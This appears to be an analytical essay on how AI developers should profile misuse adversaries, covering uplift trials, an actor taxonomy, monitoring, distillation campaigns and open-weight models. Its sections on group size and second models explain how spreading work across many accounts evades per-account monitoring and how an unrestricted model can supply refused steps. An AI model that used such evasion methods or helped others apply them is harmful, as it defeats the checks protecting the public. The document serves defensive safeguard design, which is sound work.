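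RAND's table shows that staff, time and money are not too vague or speculative to write down. Nevo and colleagues specified them for attackers nobody had yet caught, using round numbers that differ by factors of ten, and developers found the result useful enough to adopt. The Code of Practice requires signatories to state which thieves they intend to stop, but not which users. For misuse, it requires that safeguards be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, without requiring signatories to name who would apply that pressure.

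## When a missing attribute matters

Whether a missing attribute in a misuse profile matters depends on how the developer uses the profile. It can serve as a threshold actor, for deciding whether a model needs safeguards at all, or as a design adversary, for deciding how strong those safeguards must be. Many frameworks contain only one description, so developers can easily end up using it for both decisions.

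Developers' own procedures separate decisions about a model's capabilities from decisions about its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, describes a two-stage system. Developers test what a model can do, and if it crosses a threshold they add protections, check how well these work and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI writes a separate document for each stage, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. In 2025 it stopped checking safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it called "flawed". Capability tests mostly don't try to trick the model, so one that refused every question would appear safe even if a determined user could get the answers by rephrasing.

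Using one actor for both decisions can leave safeguards too weak, whichever actor the developer chooses. If the developer builds safeguards to stop the biology student from its threshold, a patient, well-funded group may get through. If it instead asks how much the model adds to what that group can already do, it may find that the model adds little, because the group employs people who know the subject. The developer might then conclude that the model needs no safeguards.

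The person who steals a model's weights and the person who later misuses the model can be different people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes an example from Google's September 2025 framework. Google reasoned that the people who would gain the most help with weapons have low to medium resources, and so "are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" on the level of RAND's category 3, a team of about ten experienced professionals. That may well be right about those people, but a criminal gang with no interest in biology could steal the weights to sell them, and the buyers would then have the model without having attacked Google.

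### Why thresholds start with expertise

Expertise is a sensible first attribute for the threshold. A model mostly gives its user knowledge, so it most helps people who lack it. If p₁ is the chance that a certain kind of person succeeds at a task with the model, and p₀ is the chance without it, the uplift is the ratio p₁/p₀, or sometimes the difference p₁ − p₀. A novice's p₀ is near zero, while an expert's is already high and leaves little room for improvement.

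But p₁ and p₀ also depend on everything else about the person. Without a laboratory, both fall to zero at any laboratory task, so the model looks harmless however good its advice is. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the American standards agency, notes that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks and that a model helps with only some of them. Anyone who runs an uplift trial therefore has to specify the details that a word like "novice" leaves open.

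### Two trials and the novices in them

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

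Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. More of the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step.

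The trial was too small to support firm conclusions. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to what a late-2026 model can add.

The trial's methods section is more useful than its results for understanding what "novice" meant. Each participant worked alone. They could read online forums but not post, and the researchers blocked email and chat and forbade homework. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory, but the laboratory was fully equipped and stocked, so the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. The researchers also used models without safety classifiers, which was right for measuring a threshold but meant that the trial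 couldn't test safeguards.

The resulting adversary works alone in a free laboratory, half days for two months. Hong and colleagues state these conditions and warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory themselves. Shortening the finding to "models barely help novices" is misleading because it omits the conditions. For example, the model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, so an earlier deadline alone might have shown a larger gap on that task.

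*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for novices who worked only at computers. They attempted eight groups of tasks relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting all they could out of the models.

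The bottom of that range, 2.63, is just above the top of Hong and colleagues' range, 2.62. This means little, because one trial scored answers and the other scored laboratory work. Still, both recruited novices and used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A developer could cite either as evidence about "novice uplift" and reach nearly opposite conclusions. The computer trial also tested novices individually, its longest task took less than two working days, and the only equipment that mattered was a computer.

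### Six attributes for open-weight models

Zhang (not the Zhang who led the computer trial) proposes that testers write down such choices before they start. The proposal began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, submitted in June 2026 and published that August. It is mainly for developers of open-weight models, who have to think about adversaries before release because they can't recall a model or patch its safeguards afterward.

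Zhang surveyed the policies of twelve developers and found little consistency. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no misuser. Meta's April 2026 revision adds "small cells" and "well-resourced" groups to its skill levels. Magic, a smaller developer, has the fullest profile. Its 2024 policy describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing.

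The taxonomy has six attributes, each divided into tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into an existing app | Does things the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery of the subject |
| Organisational capacity | One person, or up to four who share all the work | 100 or more people, with knowledge that outlasts any member |
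| Operational infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Large facilities, kept running over time |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five, which allows 12,500 different profiles.

Zhang derived the attributes using a method from information systems research by Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann. The researcher first picks one main characteristic, here the capacities that would help an adversary use AI to cause harm. The researcher then alternates between theory and data until the categories meet a list of stopping conditions, such as having no overlap between categories. The six attributes came from four earlier works: RAND's report on securing AI model weights, a newer RAND report on the biological capabilities of AI agents, an analysis of how to deter weapons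 of mass destruction, and Lockheed Martin's "Cyber Kill Chain", which divides a computer attack into seven stages.

Zhang based the tiers on other sources. For the group tiers, Zhang used a model of terrorist organisations that its author had applied to 254 real cases. The money tiers rely heavily on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's dollars. For the time tiers, Zhang combined planning periods from 272 American terrorism cases with a security company's records of how long hackers stay in a network before anyone notices. Zhang admits that these measure different phases of an attack, preparation and intrusion. Most of this evidence is also about people who had no frontier model to help them, and a model might well shorten the planning.

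Zhang gives two examples of actors that a framework might label "moderately capable". One is a radicalised microbiology graduate with a shared university laboratory, several months and under $1,000. The other is a gang of five cyber criminals with rented infrastructure, up to $1 million and less than a week. Zhang would test the graduate's case with participants who know biology and need help with planning, and the gang's case with several linked sessions in which the model fills gaps in knowledge.

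The examples also show that the tiers are hard to apply. Zhang puts the graduate in the second tier for technical sophistication, which means running one's own copy of a model, but describes the graduate as having little experience beyond consumer apps. The gang rents its infrastructure but gets the tier for actors that own and control theirs. Two people could easily score the same adversary differently, which is a problem for a scheme meant to provide a common language.

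The taxonomy leaves out motivation, intent, dedication and tactics, all of which are on the IAEA's list for nuclear sites. Zhang's method makes this almost inevitable, because the overarching characteristic covers only capacities. The prose describes the graduate as "ideologically committed" and says the gang wants money, but the profile has no place for either fact. Insiders appear only as one route to the second infrastructure tier, alongside others such as university laboratories. The number of people has no row of its own either, and the smallest group can grow from one person to four without changing tier.

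Some of these omissions make sense for open-weight models, because anyone can download the model without an accomplice at the developer, and there is no account monitoring to evade. They make less sense for a model that the developer hosts, because its user has to deal with the developer's staff and systems throughout. The taxonomy therefore describes a threshold actor much more fully, but it would need more attributes to describe a design adversary for a hosted model. Zhang also tells evaluators to specify attributes independently, without anything like the IAEA's rule that the combination must be realistic. As a result, some of the 12,500 profiles, such as an institution of a hundred people with under $1,000, probably don't match any real actor.

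### The argument for fuller profiles

Whether a safeguard works depends on who is trying to get past it. A classifier that stops every curious teenager may not stop a chemist, so a claim that it works is incomplete unless it says against whom. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers five steps. They state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The list should include safeguards that block harmful behaviour, safeguards that keep people out altogether, and arrangements for keeping both effective as new jailbreaks appear. In the first step, the institute calls it "valuable" to name the threat actors and any assumptions, but it leaves developers to choose which of the actors' features to state. The document doesn't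 cover theft of the model.

The argument also requires that attributes other than expertise affect how well someone can attack a safeguard. Developers evidently think some of them do. OpenAI's suggested measures include how far testers get for the resources they use, how many accounts they can open undetected, and how long the company takes to patch a known jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some classifiers miss a harmful request if the user breaks it into innocent-looking steps or spreads it across accounts. This evidence concerns only money, accounts and time, so it doesn't show that every attribute on the nuclear list matters.

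Testers who are given no value for an attribute end up supplying one themselves. A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, always has a headcount, a budget and a deadline, even if nobody chose them to resemble a real attacker's. NIST advises developers to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant threat actor. If the team falls short, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or dividing a hard task into easier pieces. NIST also wants assessors to consider motivation and how many malicious actors may exist, though that is different from how many would work together in one group. Like the developers, it discusses insiders in connection with unauthorised access to the model.

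The weakest step in this argument is the claim that when a profile omits an attribute, the red team's own value for it is usually lower than a credible attacker's. Some evidence supports the claim. NIST concedes that organisations may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's resources, time or rare expertise. Zhang also cites UK research in which models did better at cyber tasks when they had larger computing budgets, so tests on small budgets had understated what attackers could do. But a company can hire testers who are better at jailbreaking than most criminals, and NIST recommends giving them at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. Omitting an attribute can therefore make a safeguard look stronger or weaker than it is, and a fuller profile would at least let the developer check which.

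### Objections

Developers can fairly reply that their thresholds were never meant as design specifications, and the two-stage system supports this. A threshold does not need to state how long an attacker will keep trying to jailbreak the model. But the adversary that the safeguards are designed to stop then has to be described somewhere else. The part of OpenAI's framework about safeguards against "malicious users" gives professional hackers and terrorists as examples without indicating how many there are or what they can spend, so the gap remains there.

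Perhaps the detail is in documents that outsiders don't see. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, each Safeguards Report covers the ways harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. An attacker profile would fit easily in such a report but isn't required. OpenAI says its capability tests approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of a model, so it has some attacker in mind. It may redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property.

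So some of the missing detail probably does exist. A developer could show this as the NRC does, by naming its attributes publicly and keeping the sensitive values secret.

Expertise tends to rise with money and group size, but the link is loose, so a developer that specifies expertise has not specified the other two. Specialists cost money and often work in teams, and in RAND's five categories of weight thief, skill, staff and budget all rise together. But Zhang's graduate has advanced training, almost no money and no colleagues. Frontier models may loosen the link further. A rich group without scientists used to have to recruit some, which took time and risked exposure. If a model can stand in for the scientists, the group becomes dangerous while its members are still, in OpenAI's terms, novices. A developer also can't infer much from someone's expertise about whether they have an accomplice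 at the AI company or how patient they are.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Adding all twenty of the IAEA's attributes to every AI framework would waste effort. To decide whether an attribute is needed, a developer can take an adversary that a safeguard stops, change that attribute within credible bounds while keeping expertise and everything else fixed, and check whether the safeguard now fails. If it does, the developer needs to specify the attribute. If no credible value makes the safeguard fail, the attribute can be left out, at least for that safeguard.

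Let F(a) be the chance that an adversary with attribute list a gets seriously dangerous help past the safeguard, and let L be the highest chance the developer will accept. The safeguard passes if F(a) ≤ L. An attribute matters if changing it alone can push F(a) above L.

Leaving firearms out of an AI misuse actor profile doesn't matter. A nuclear design basis threat has to include them because guards have to survive them, but a rifle doesn't help a user get past a classifier.

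The test is limited to "credible bounds" so that analysts don't simply imagine the worst. The new value needs some support from the record of real attackers or from a sound argument about what they could do next, and it must be consistent with the values held fixed. If one change forces another, the analyst should make the smallest extra change that keeps the adversary realistic, and report it. As in the IAEA's rule about existing defences, the analyst also shouldn't rule out a value just because present safeguards would probably deter such an adversary.

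The result depends on which safeguard is tested. An attribute might make account bans useless but leave the model's refusals as strong as before. The test also requires a safeguard that works against the starting adversary, and NIST describes current ones as "often brittle". If a lone novice can already get through, the test can't show whether adding colleagues or money matters. Two changes that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together, for example if ten people could beat a safeguard only by working at it for a year, so the test should include the more plausible pairs.

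The clearest evidence would come from red teams that differed in only one attribute, as Hong and colleagues' two groups differed only in whether they had the models.

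## Number of people

Group size is the easiest attribute to vary in such a comparison, because a developer can hire more testers. At a nuclear site, group size determines how many entrances the attackers can target at once, and therefore how many guards the site needs. Suppose it takes three people to force an entrance. Five attackers can force only one at a time, but six can split into two groups of three, so the guards must defend two entrances at once. Because the danger rises in steps, misjudging the group's size by one person may be a serious mistake or may make no difference.

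American nuclear plants must staff for the number of attackers given in the secret documents. *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, a companion to the rule that describes the adversary, requires a plant to be able at all times to detect attackers, assess what they are doing, and defeat any force up to the strength the NRC has described. In April 2003 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a revised adversary and issued a separate order on guard training. A notice in the Federal Register (2009) lists the results of these and related orders, including more patrols, stronger guard forces and extra guard posts. How much of this was due to a larger assumed number of attackers isn't public.

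A 2005 law required the NRC to consider attacks by "multiple coordinated teams of a large number of individuals", as the NRC noted when it rewrote the rule. Lyman's article in Nuclear Engineering International helps explain why the older number was so low. In the 1970s, the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. The nearly twenty attackers of 11 September 2001 planned for months inside the United States without anyone stopping them.

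The old assumption was too confident, but it had some basis, because each new member of a conspiracy is another person who can talk, quit or attract the police. Extra people make a group stronger but easier to catch, and both effects also apply to groups that misuse an AI model.

### People, accounts and agents

Each attacker at a nuclear plant is one person, physically present at one entrance. On an AI service, one person can hold fifty accounts, or ten people can share one. A single user can also run hundreds of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. Anthropic's phrase "relatively small teams" refers to a number of people, but most misuse safeguards cannot count people.

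A bigger group can work on several of a project's problems at once and keep going after a failure. Zhang divides groups at roughly four, twelve, thirty and a hundred members, and each step up adds to the organisation, first a leader and then specialised roles. Zhang cites research by Asal and Rethemeyer that links the size and connectedness of terrorist organisations to how lethal they are.

If a model's safeguards stop a lone novice, the main advantage of adding nineteen colleagues who know no more is speed. Refusals and classifiers that evaluate one exchange at a time both depend on the text of the exchange, so twenty people who send the same request should get the same result as one. The group can try more ideas in a day, and anyone who finds a working jailbreak can share it, but a patient individual could make just as many attempts over a longer period. A developer can roughly test whether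 either safeguard would hold against twenty people by giving one tester twenty times as many attempts.

Monitoring is much more sensitive to numbers. Imagine a system that gives every exchange a suspicion score and alerts a reviewer when an account's total reaches T. If a project adds up to S points and its members spread the work evenly over n accounts, each account collects S/n points. No account triggers an alert if

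n > S/T.

If monitoring adds up points for each account and has a limit of 20, a group can split a 300-point project among sixteen accounts, keeping each below the limit and making each look like it belongs to a mildly curious customer. Real monitoring is more sophisticated, but any system that judges accounts separately has some version of this weakness. A developer who relies on such a system needs to specify how large a group it is guarding against.

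The n in the formula is the number of accounts, though, so one person with sixteen accounts does as well as sixteen people with one each. Whether the number of people matters depends on the developer's access checks. If opening an account takes only an email address, a lone attacker can open many. If the developer requires one account per verified person, the lone attacker needs false identities, while sixteen real people can use their own passports. Identity checks therefore work well against one person with many accounts but poorly against a real group.

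Bans and vetted access also get weaker as groups get larger. Banning a person's only account may end that person's project, but a group of sixteen that loses one account keeps everything it has learned. A group also needs only one qualifying member to get vetted access. If one person in fifty works somewhere a developer would approve, a random group of four has about an 8% chance of including such a person, and a random group of forty has about a 55% chance. Real groups don't recruit at random, and a group that wanted such a member would look for one.

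### Linking accounts

The obvious remedy is to add up suspicious use across accounts that seem to belong together. Developers already do some of this to detect companies that copy their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders to distill Claude in this way, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

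| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted to copy | Some of the evidence Anthropic used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised timing, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
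| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could get through in a month. But Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, and if Anthropic found them all, they must have averaged thousands of exchanges each. The developers bought access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. In Anthropic's example of a copying prompt, the user asks Claude to act as a careful data analyst. This would look harmless in one conversation, but variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

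Anthropic competes with these companies and used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips, so it isn't a neutral source. But it can count from its own logs, and it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, three leading American developers disclosed such campaigns that February, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access restrictions.

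These campaigns aimed to copy a model, not to build weapons. They show that organisations with money coordinate thousands of accounts, which makes a large value of n credible for at least some adversaries. They are weaker evidence about how well a developer could catch a weapons project. Copying a model takes an enormous number of similar requests, and the repetition exposed the campaigns. A group working on a weapon might need only a few hundred answers, all to different questions.

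Linking accounts also intrudes on customers' privacy, because a developer has to compare their payment details, network addresses and habits, and perhaps what they write. Anthropic was able to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. The same methods would work on a journalist or a political dissident who had a good reason to use a separate account. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so the effects of a mistaken link could extend beyond one company. The sixteen people with their own passports probably have their own bank cards and home addresses too, so the developer would have to link them by the content of their conversations, which is the most intrusive method.

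The other drawback is false alarms. Families, offices and university courses all produce clusters of related accounts. Suppose a developer's software sorts customers into a million such clusters, of which five are dangerous. Even if it catches all five and wrongly flags only one innocent cluster in a thousand, it will flag about a thousand innocent clusters along with the five dangerous ones. To find the five, reviewers would have to read the conversations of many innocent people. Anthropic's announcement includes no figure for how many innocent accounts its detectors flagged.

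Adding up scores across a cluster makes this worse. Thirty biology students who score two points each for their coursework have a total of sixty, three times the limit in the earlier example. The developer could raise the limit in proportion to the size of the cluster, but then the sixteen conspirators would escape detection again, because each of them scores below twenty. Since the total alone can't distinguish the students from the conspirators, the software or a human reviewer has to judge whether the questions fit together as parts of one project. Questions from a lecture course mostly wouldn't. A developer could reduce false alarms by linking only accounts that have already asked about the most dangerous subjects, but might then miss members of a group whose own questions were harmless.

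### Aum Shinrikyo

No known group outside government has put more people and money into biological weapons than Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Much of what outsiders know about its biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, assesses its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

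The cult started as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, when it also had about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. Bleek writes that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and Zhang estimates that the sarin programme alone cost about $69 million in 2026 prices. The head of the biological programme had trained in agricultural and veterinary medicine before starting doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

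From 1990, the cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a study of a different cult, counts ten failed attempts. No one is known to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Aum's chemical programme, however, killed about twenty people and injured many more in two sarin attacks, in 1994 and 1995.

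Bleek's best guess is that the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism, and that it would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. The head of the programme was not a microbiologist and lacked practical experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", said Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig thought that chemical weapons were more a matter of suitable training and following a recipe. But Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) found problems in the cult's chemical and nuclear efforts too, which they blamed on fantastical thinking, ideological constraints that the cult imposed on itself, and a capricious leadership. Another thousand followers would not have fixed these problems or the programme head's inexperience.

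The number that belongs in a profile of Aum is also hard to determine. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the killings and released the chemical and biological agents. Ordinary members staffed the production buildings, and Bleek thinks many of them didn't know what they were helping to make. The IAEA counts supporters as well as attackers, which would give a figure well above twelve but far below 10,000.

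For an AI developer, those unwitting members could matter more than the inner circle. A follower who knows nothing of the plan can open an account under their real name and ask one innocent question on someone else's behalf. The follower would pass identity checks because the identity is real. Unlike a lone extremist, a cult of 10,000 has a supply of such people.

Aum's size did make it visible, as the old nuclear planners would have predicted. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, fearing a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know existed. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The authorities had several pieces of evidence but didn't connect them. An AI developer can similarly have all of a group's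 conversations without recognising that they come from one group.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that groups like Aum could do far more damage with AI to guide them step by step. That is plausible where a group lacks expertise, and a good adviser might have spotted early that Aum's programme was producing nothing useful. But a model can't make a group's leader listen. Aum tested its supposed toxin on mice, saw no effect, and sprayed it around Tokyo anyway.

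### Agents as staff

AI agents may make some of these head counts out of date. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment by an international group of experts, describes AI "co-scientists" that can generate hypotheses, design experiments and do other tasks that used to take teams of human experts weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, says that agents can also operate biological software and laboratory equipment.

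One person running a thousand agents for a day gets 24,000 hours of agent time, about as many hours as thirteen people work in a year. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a scientist's, and somebody has to choose the task and check the results. But one person with enough money could run more agents than most companies have employees.

A weapons group with AI agents could probably do without many of its analysts, programmers and planners. It would still need people to collect deliveries and do most of the laboratory work, and humans are "essential for oversight and implementation", according to the 2025 update. It would also need people to pass developers' identity checks, because an agent has no passport.

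Agents have less effect on the safeguards than one would expect from their number. If one customer runs a thousand of them through a single account, all their suspicious requests count towards that account's total, which makes the customer easier to notice. Human assistants can talk among themselves where no developer can listen, whereas agents that run on a developer's own computers leave a record there, and the developer's safeguards can check every request they make. The developer has neither advantage when the agents run on an open-weight model on private machines. Someone with enough computing power could have such agents run accounts on other companies' services, which would give one person the reach of a reseller network.

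Using AI agents instead of people changes the tradeoff between a group's capability and its secrecy. Human recruits sometimes have second thoughts, and the more of them a group needs, the more likely it is that one will back out or go to the police. Shortly before its 1995 sarin attack, Aum planned to release botulinum toxin in a Tokyo subway station, but the attempt failed because a member chose to leave the toxin out of the devices. An agent may refuse a task if its developer trained it to, but someone who holds the weights can train away most of that tendency to refuse. If a developer assumes a small group because large ones get caught, that assumption may not hold for groups that use agents in place of recruits.

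## Weapons, tools and money

AI agents that replace recruits need computers, and somebody has to pay for them. A nuclear design basis threat includes equipment and funding because they determine how strong each barrier must be. A steel door that delays attackers with hand tools for ten minutes might delay attackers with a power saw for only one, and the size of the vehicle bomb determines how far the outer barrier must be from the reactor.

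The IAEA's model table divides equipment quite finely, with weapons ranging from knives to automatic weapons. The tools row includes "tools available on-site", because attackers can use what they find at the plant. The cyber rows distinguish standard software from malware and from programs the attackers wrote themselves. An adversary without weapons or explosives may still have tools and funding.

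For someone misusing an AI model, the closest equivalents are computing power, other AI models, biological design software, access to a laboratory, and the money to buy any of these. Biological design software is used to design molecules such as proteins, and many of these programs are AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. Hosted models often come with tools "on site" too, such as web search, so the user doesn't have to own them.

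### Getting help and using it

Some equipment helps an adversary get past a safeguard, and some only helps them do harm afterwards. If F is again the chance of getting dangerous help past the safeguard, let H be the chance that the adversary then manages to cause the harm. The overall chance of harm is

F × H.

Laboratory equipment raises H but does not change F. A classifier gets the same input whether a question comes from a well-equipped laboratory or a kitchen. Under the one-attribute test, a developer can therefore leave laboratories out of the design adversary for a classifier. Access checks are a partial exception, because someone may be approved on the basis of a job at a real laboratory.

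Laboratories still affect how often the developer can let a classifier fail. If R is the highest overall chance of harm the developer will accept, the limit on F is

L = R/H.

If R is one in 10,000 and H is 1%, the classifier can fail against at most 1% of such adversaries. If better equipment raises H to 10%, the limit falls to 0.1%. The pass mark becomes ten times stricter even though the equipment doesn't make the attack on the classifier any stronger. Whoever sets the pass mark therefore needs to know how many adversaries might have a laboratory, although the red team doesn't need one to test the classifier.

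| Equipment | Effect on getting past a safeguard | Effect on causing harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Runs private models that can automate attempts | Runs agents and long computations |
| A second model with fewer restrictions | Supplies what the first model refuses | Gives advice throughout |
| Biological design software | Usually none, but may replace some refused help | Improves designs |
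| Laboratory access | None for a classifier; may help with access checks | Large for biological and chemical weapons, little for cyber attacks |
| Money | Buys accounts, computing power and skilled people | Buys materials, premises and staff |

### A second model with fewer restrictions

Developers usually test a safeguard by checking whether people can get dangerous help from the protected model. But an adversary can use several models. For example, a project might have ten necessary steps. A closed model is capable of helping with all ten but refuses the two that are obviously dangerous. An older open-weight model, whose users have trained away its refusals, can help with only six, but those include the two that the closed model refuses.

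If the two models were tested separately, both might pass, the closed model because it never gave a dangerous answer and the open-weight model because it couldn't finish the project. A person with access to both could still get help with all ten necessary steps, because each model would help with the steps the other didn't.

An actor can use a weaker model for the steps a stronger one refuses only if the weaker model can do them. If those steps are also the hardest, the weaker model is no use until somebody releases a better one. A developer therefore gains most from refusing steps that are both dangerous and difficult, and much less from refusing dangerous steps that any free model can do.

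Access to a second model clearly matters under the one-attribute test. A lone novice with no money can download a model or use one that someone else hosts, which may make a blocked project feasible. If the developer counts only forbidden answers from its own model as failures, the safeguard still passes, because that model gave none. To catch the problem, the developer has to assess whether an adversary with both models could finish the dangerous part of the project, and how much its own model contributed.

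Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes a broader version of this point, warning that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk" of cyber attacks. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber security services. Its report is mainly about a model's surrounding software, tools and autonomy, so it only indirectly supports the argument about two models.

The evidence that capable models with weak restrictions exist is better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers found much the same with the previous version, GLM-5.2. It refused none of the offensive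 cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that safeguards left its own tests of recent open-weight models "largely unimpeded".

### How far open-weight models lag behind

How much a second model adds depends on how good it is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the overall lag behind closed models at 93 days on 3 December, based on a general index of model ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier.

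The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. It measures how old the open-weight leader's level of ability is, not how long open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model, at 368. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

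The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed models in cyber security. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's general index that covers only cyber security. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

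The two figures differ in subject, index and date, and Epoch published its figure before the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights came out. The subject probably explains some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the group's work, gives an overall lag of four months in May 2026, which is also shorter than its cyber figure. Developers can also widen the cyber lag. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

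That reduction may not have achieved much. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a post from 8 December, found the two models about equal on three simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before the Kimi weights. That gap is within the lag of four to seven months reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The four-month figure came from short tasks that test particular skills, and the seven-month figure came from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

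All these figures depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks made some time after January 2025, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a test they have seen, so Raschka's figure of three months may somewhat understate the lag of open-weight models. For biology, The Next Web gives only "a few months", citing SaferAI. A developer worried about biological weapons would need to measure that lag itself.

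AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before everyone has similar ones without the safeguards. For a misuse profile, the lag indicates how strong the second model is. A developer could assume that its design adversary has an unrestricted model as good as the best closed model of three months ago, or perhaps six months ago for cyber attacks. Stating the attribute as a lag is better than naming a model, because a named model would soon be out of date. The IAEA suggests reviewing a nuclear threat assessment every 12 to 18 months, and several new models could take the open-weight lead between reviews.

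### What money buys

Money can raise both F and H. An adversary can spend it on accounts and skilled jailbreakers, or on premises and materials. The funded team that Anthropic describes could do both, although Aum Shinrikyo had millions and still failed to produce a working biological weapon.

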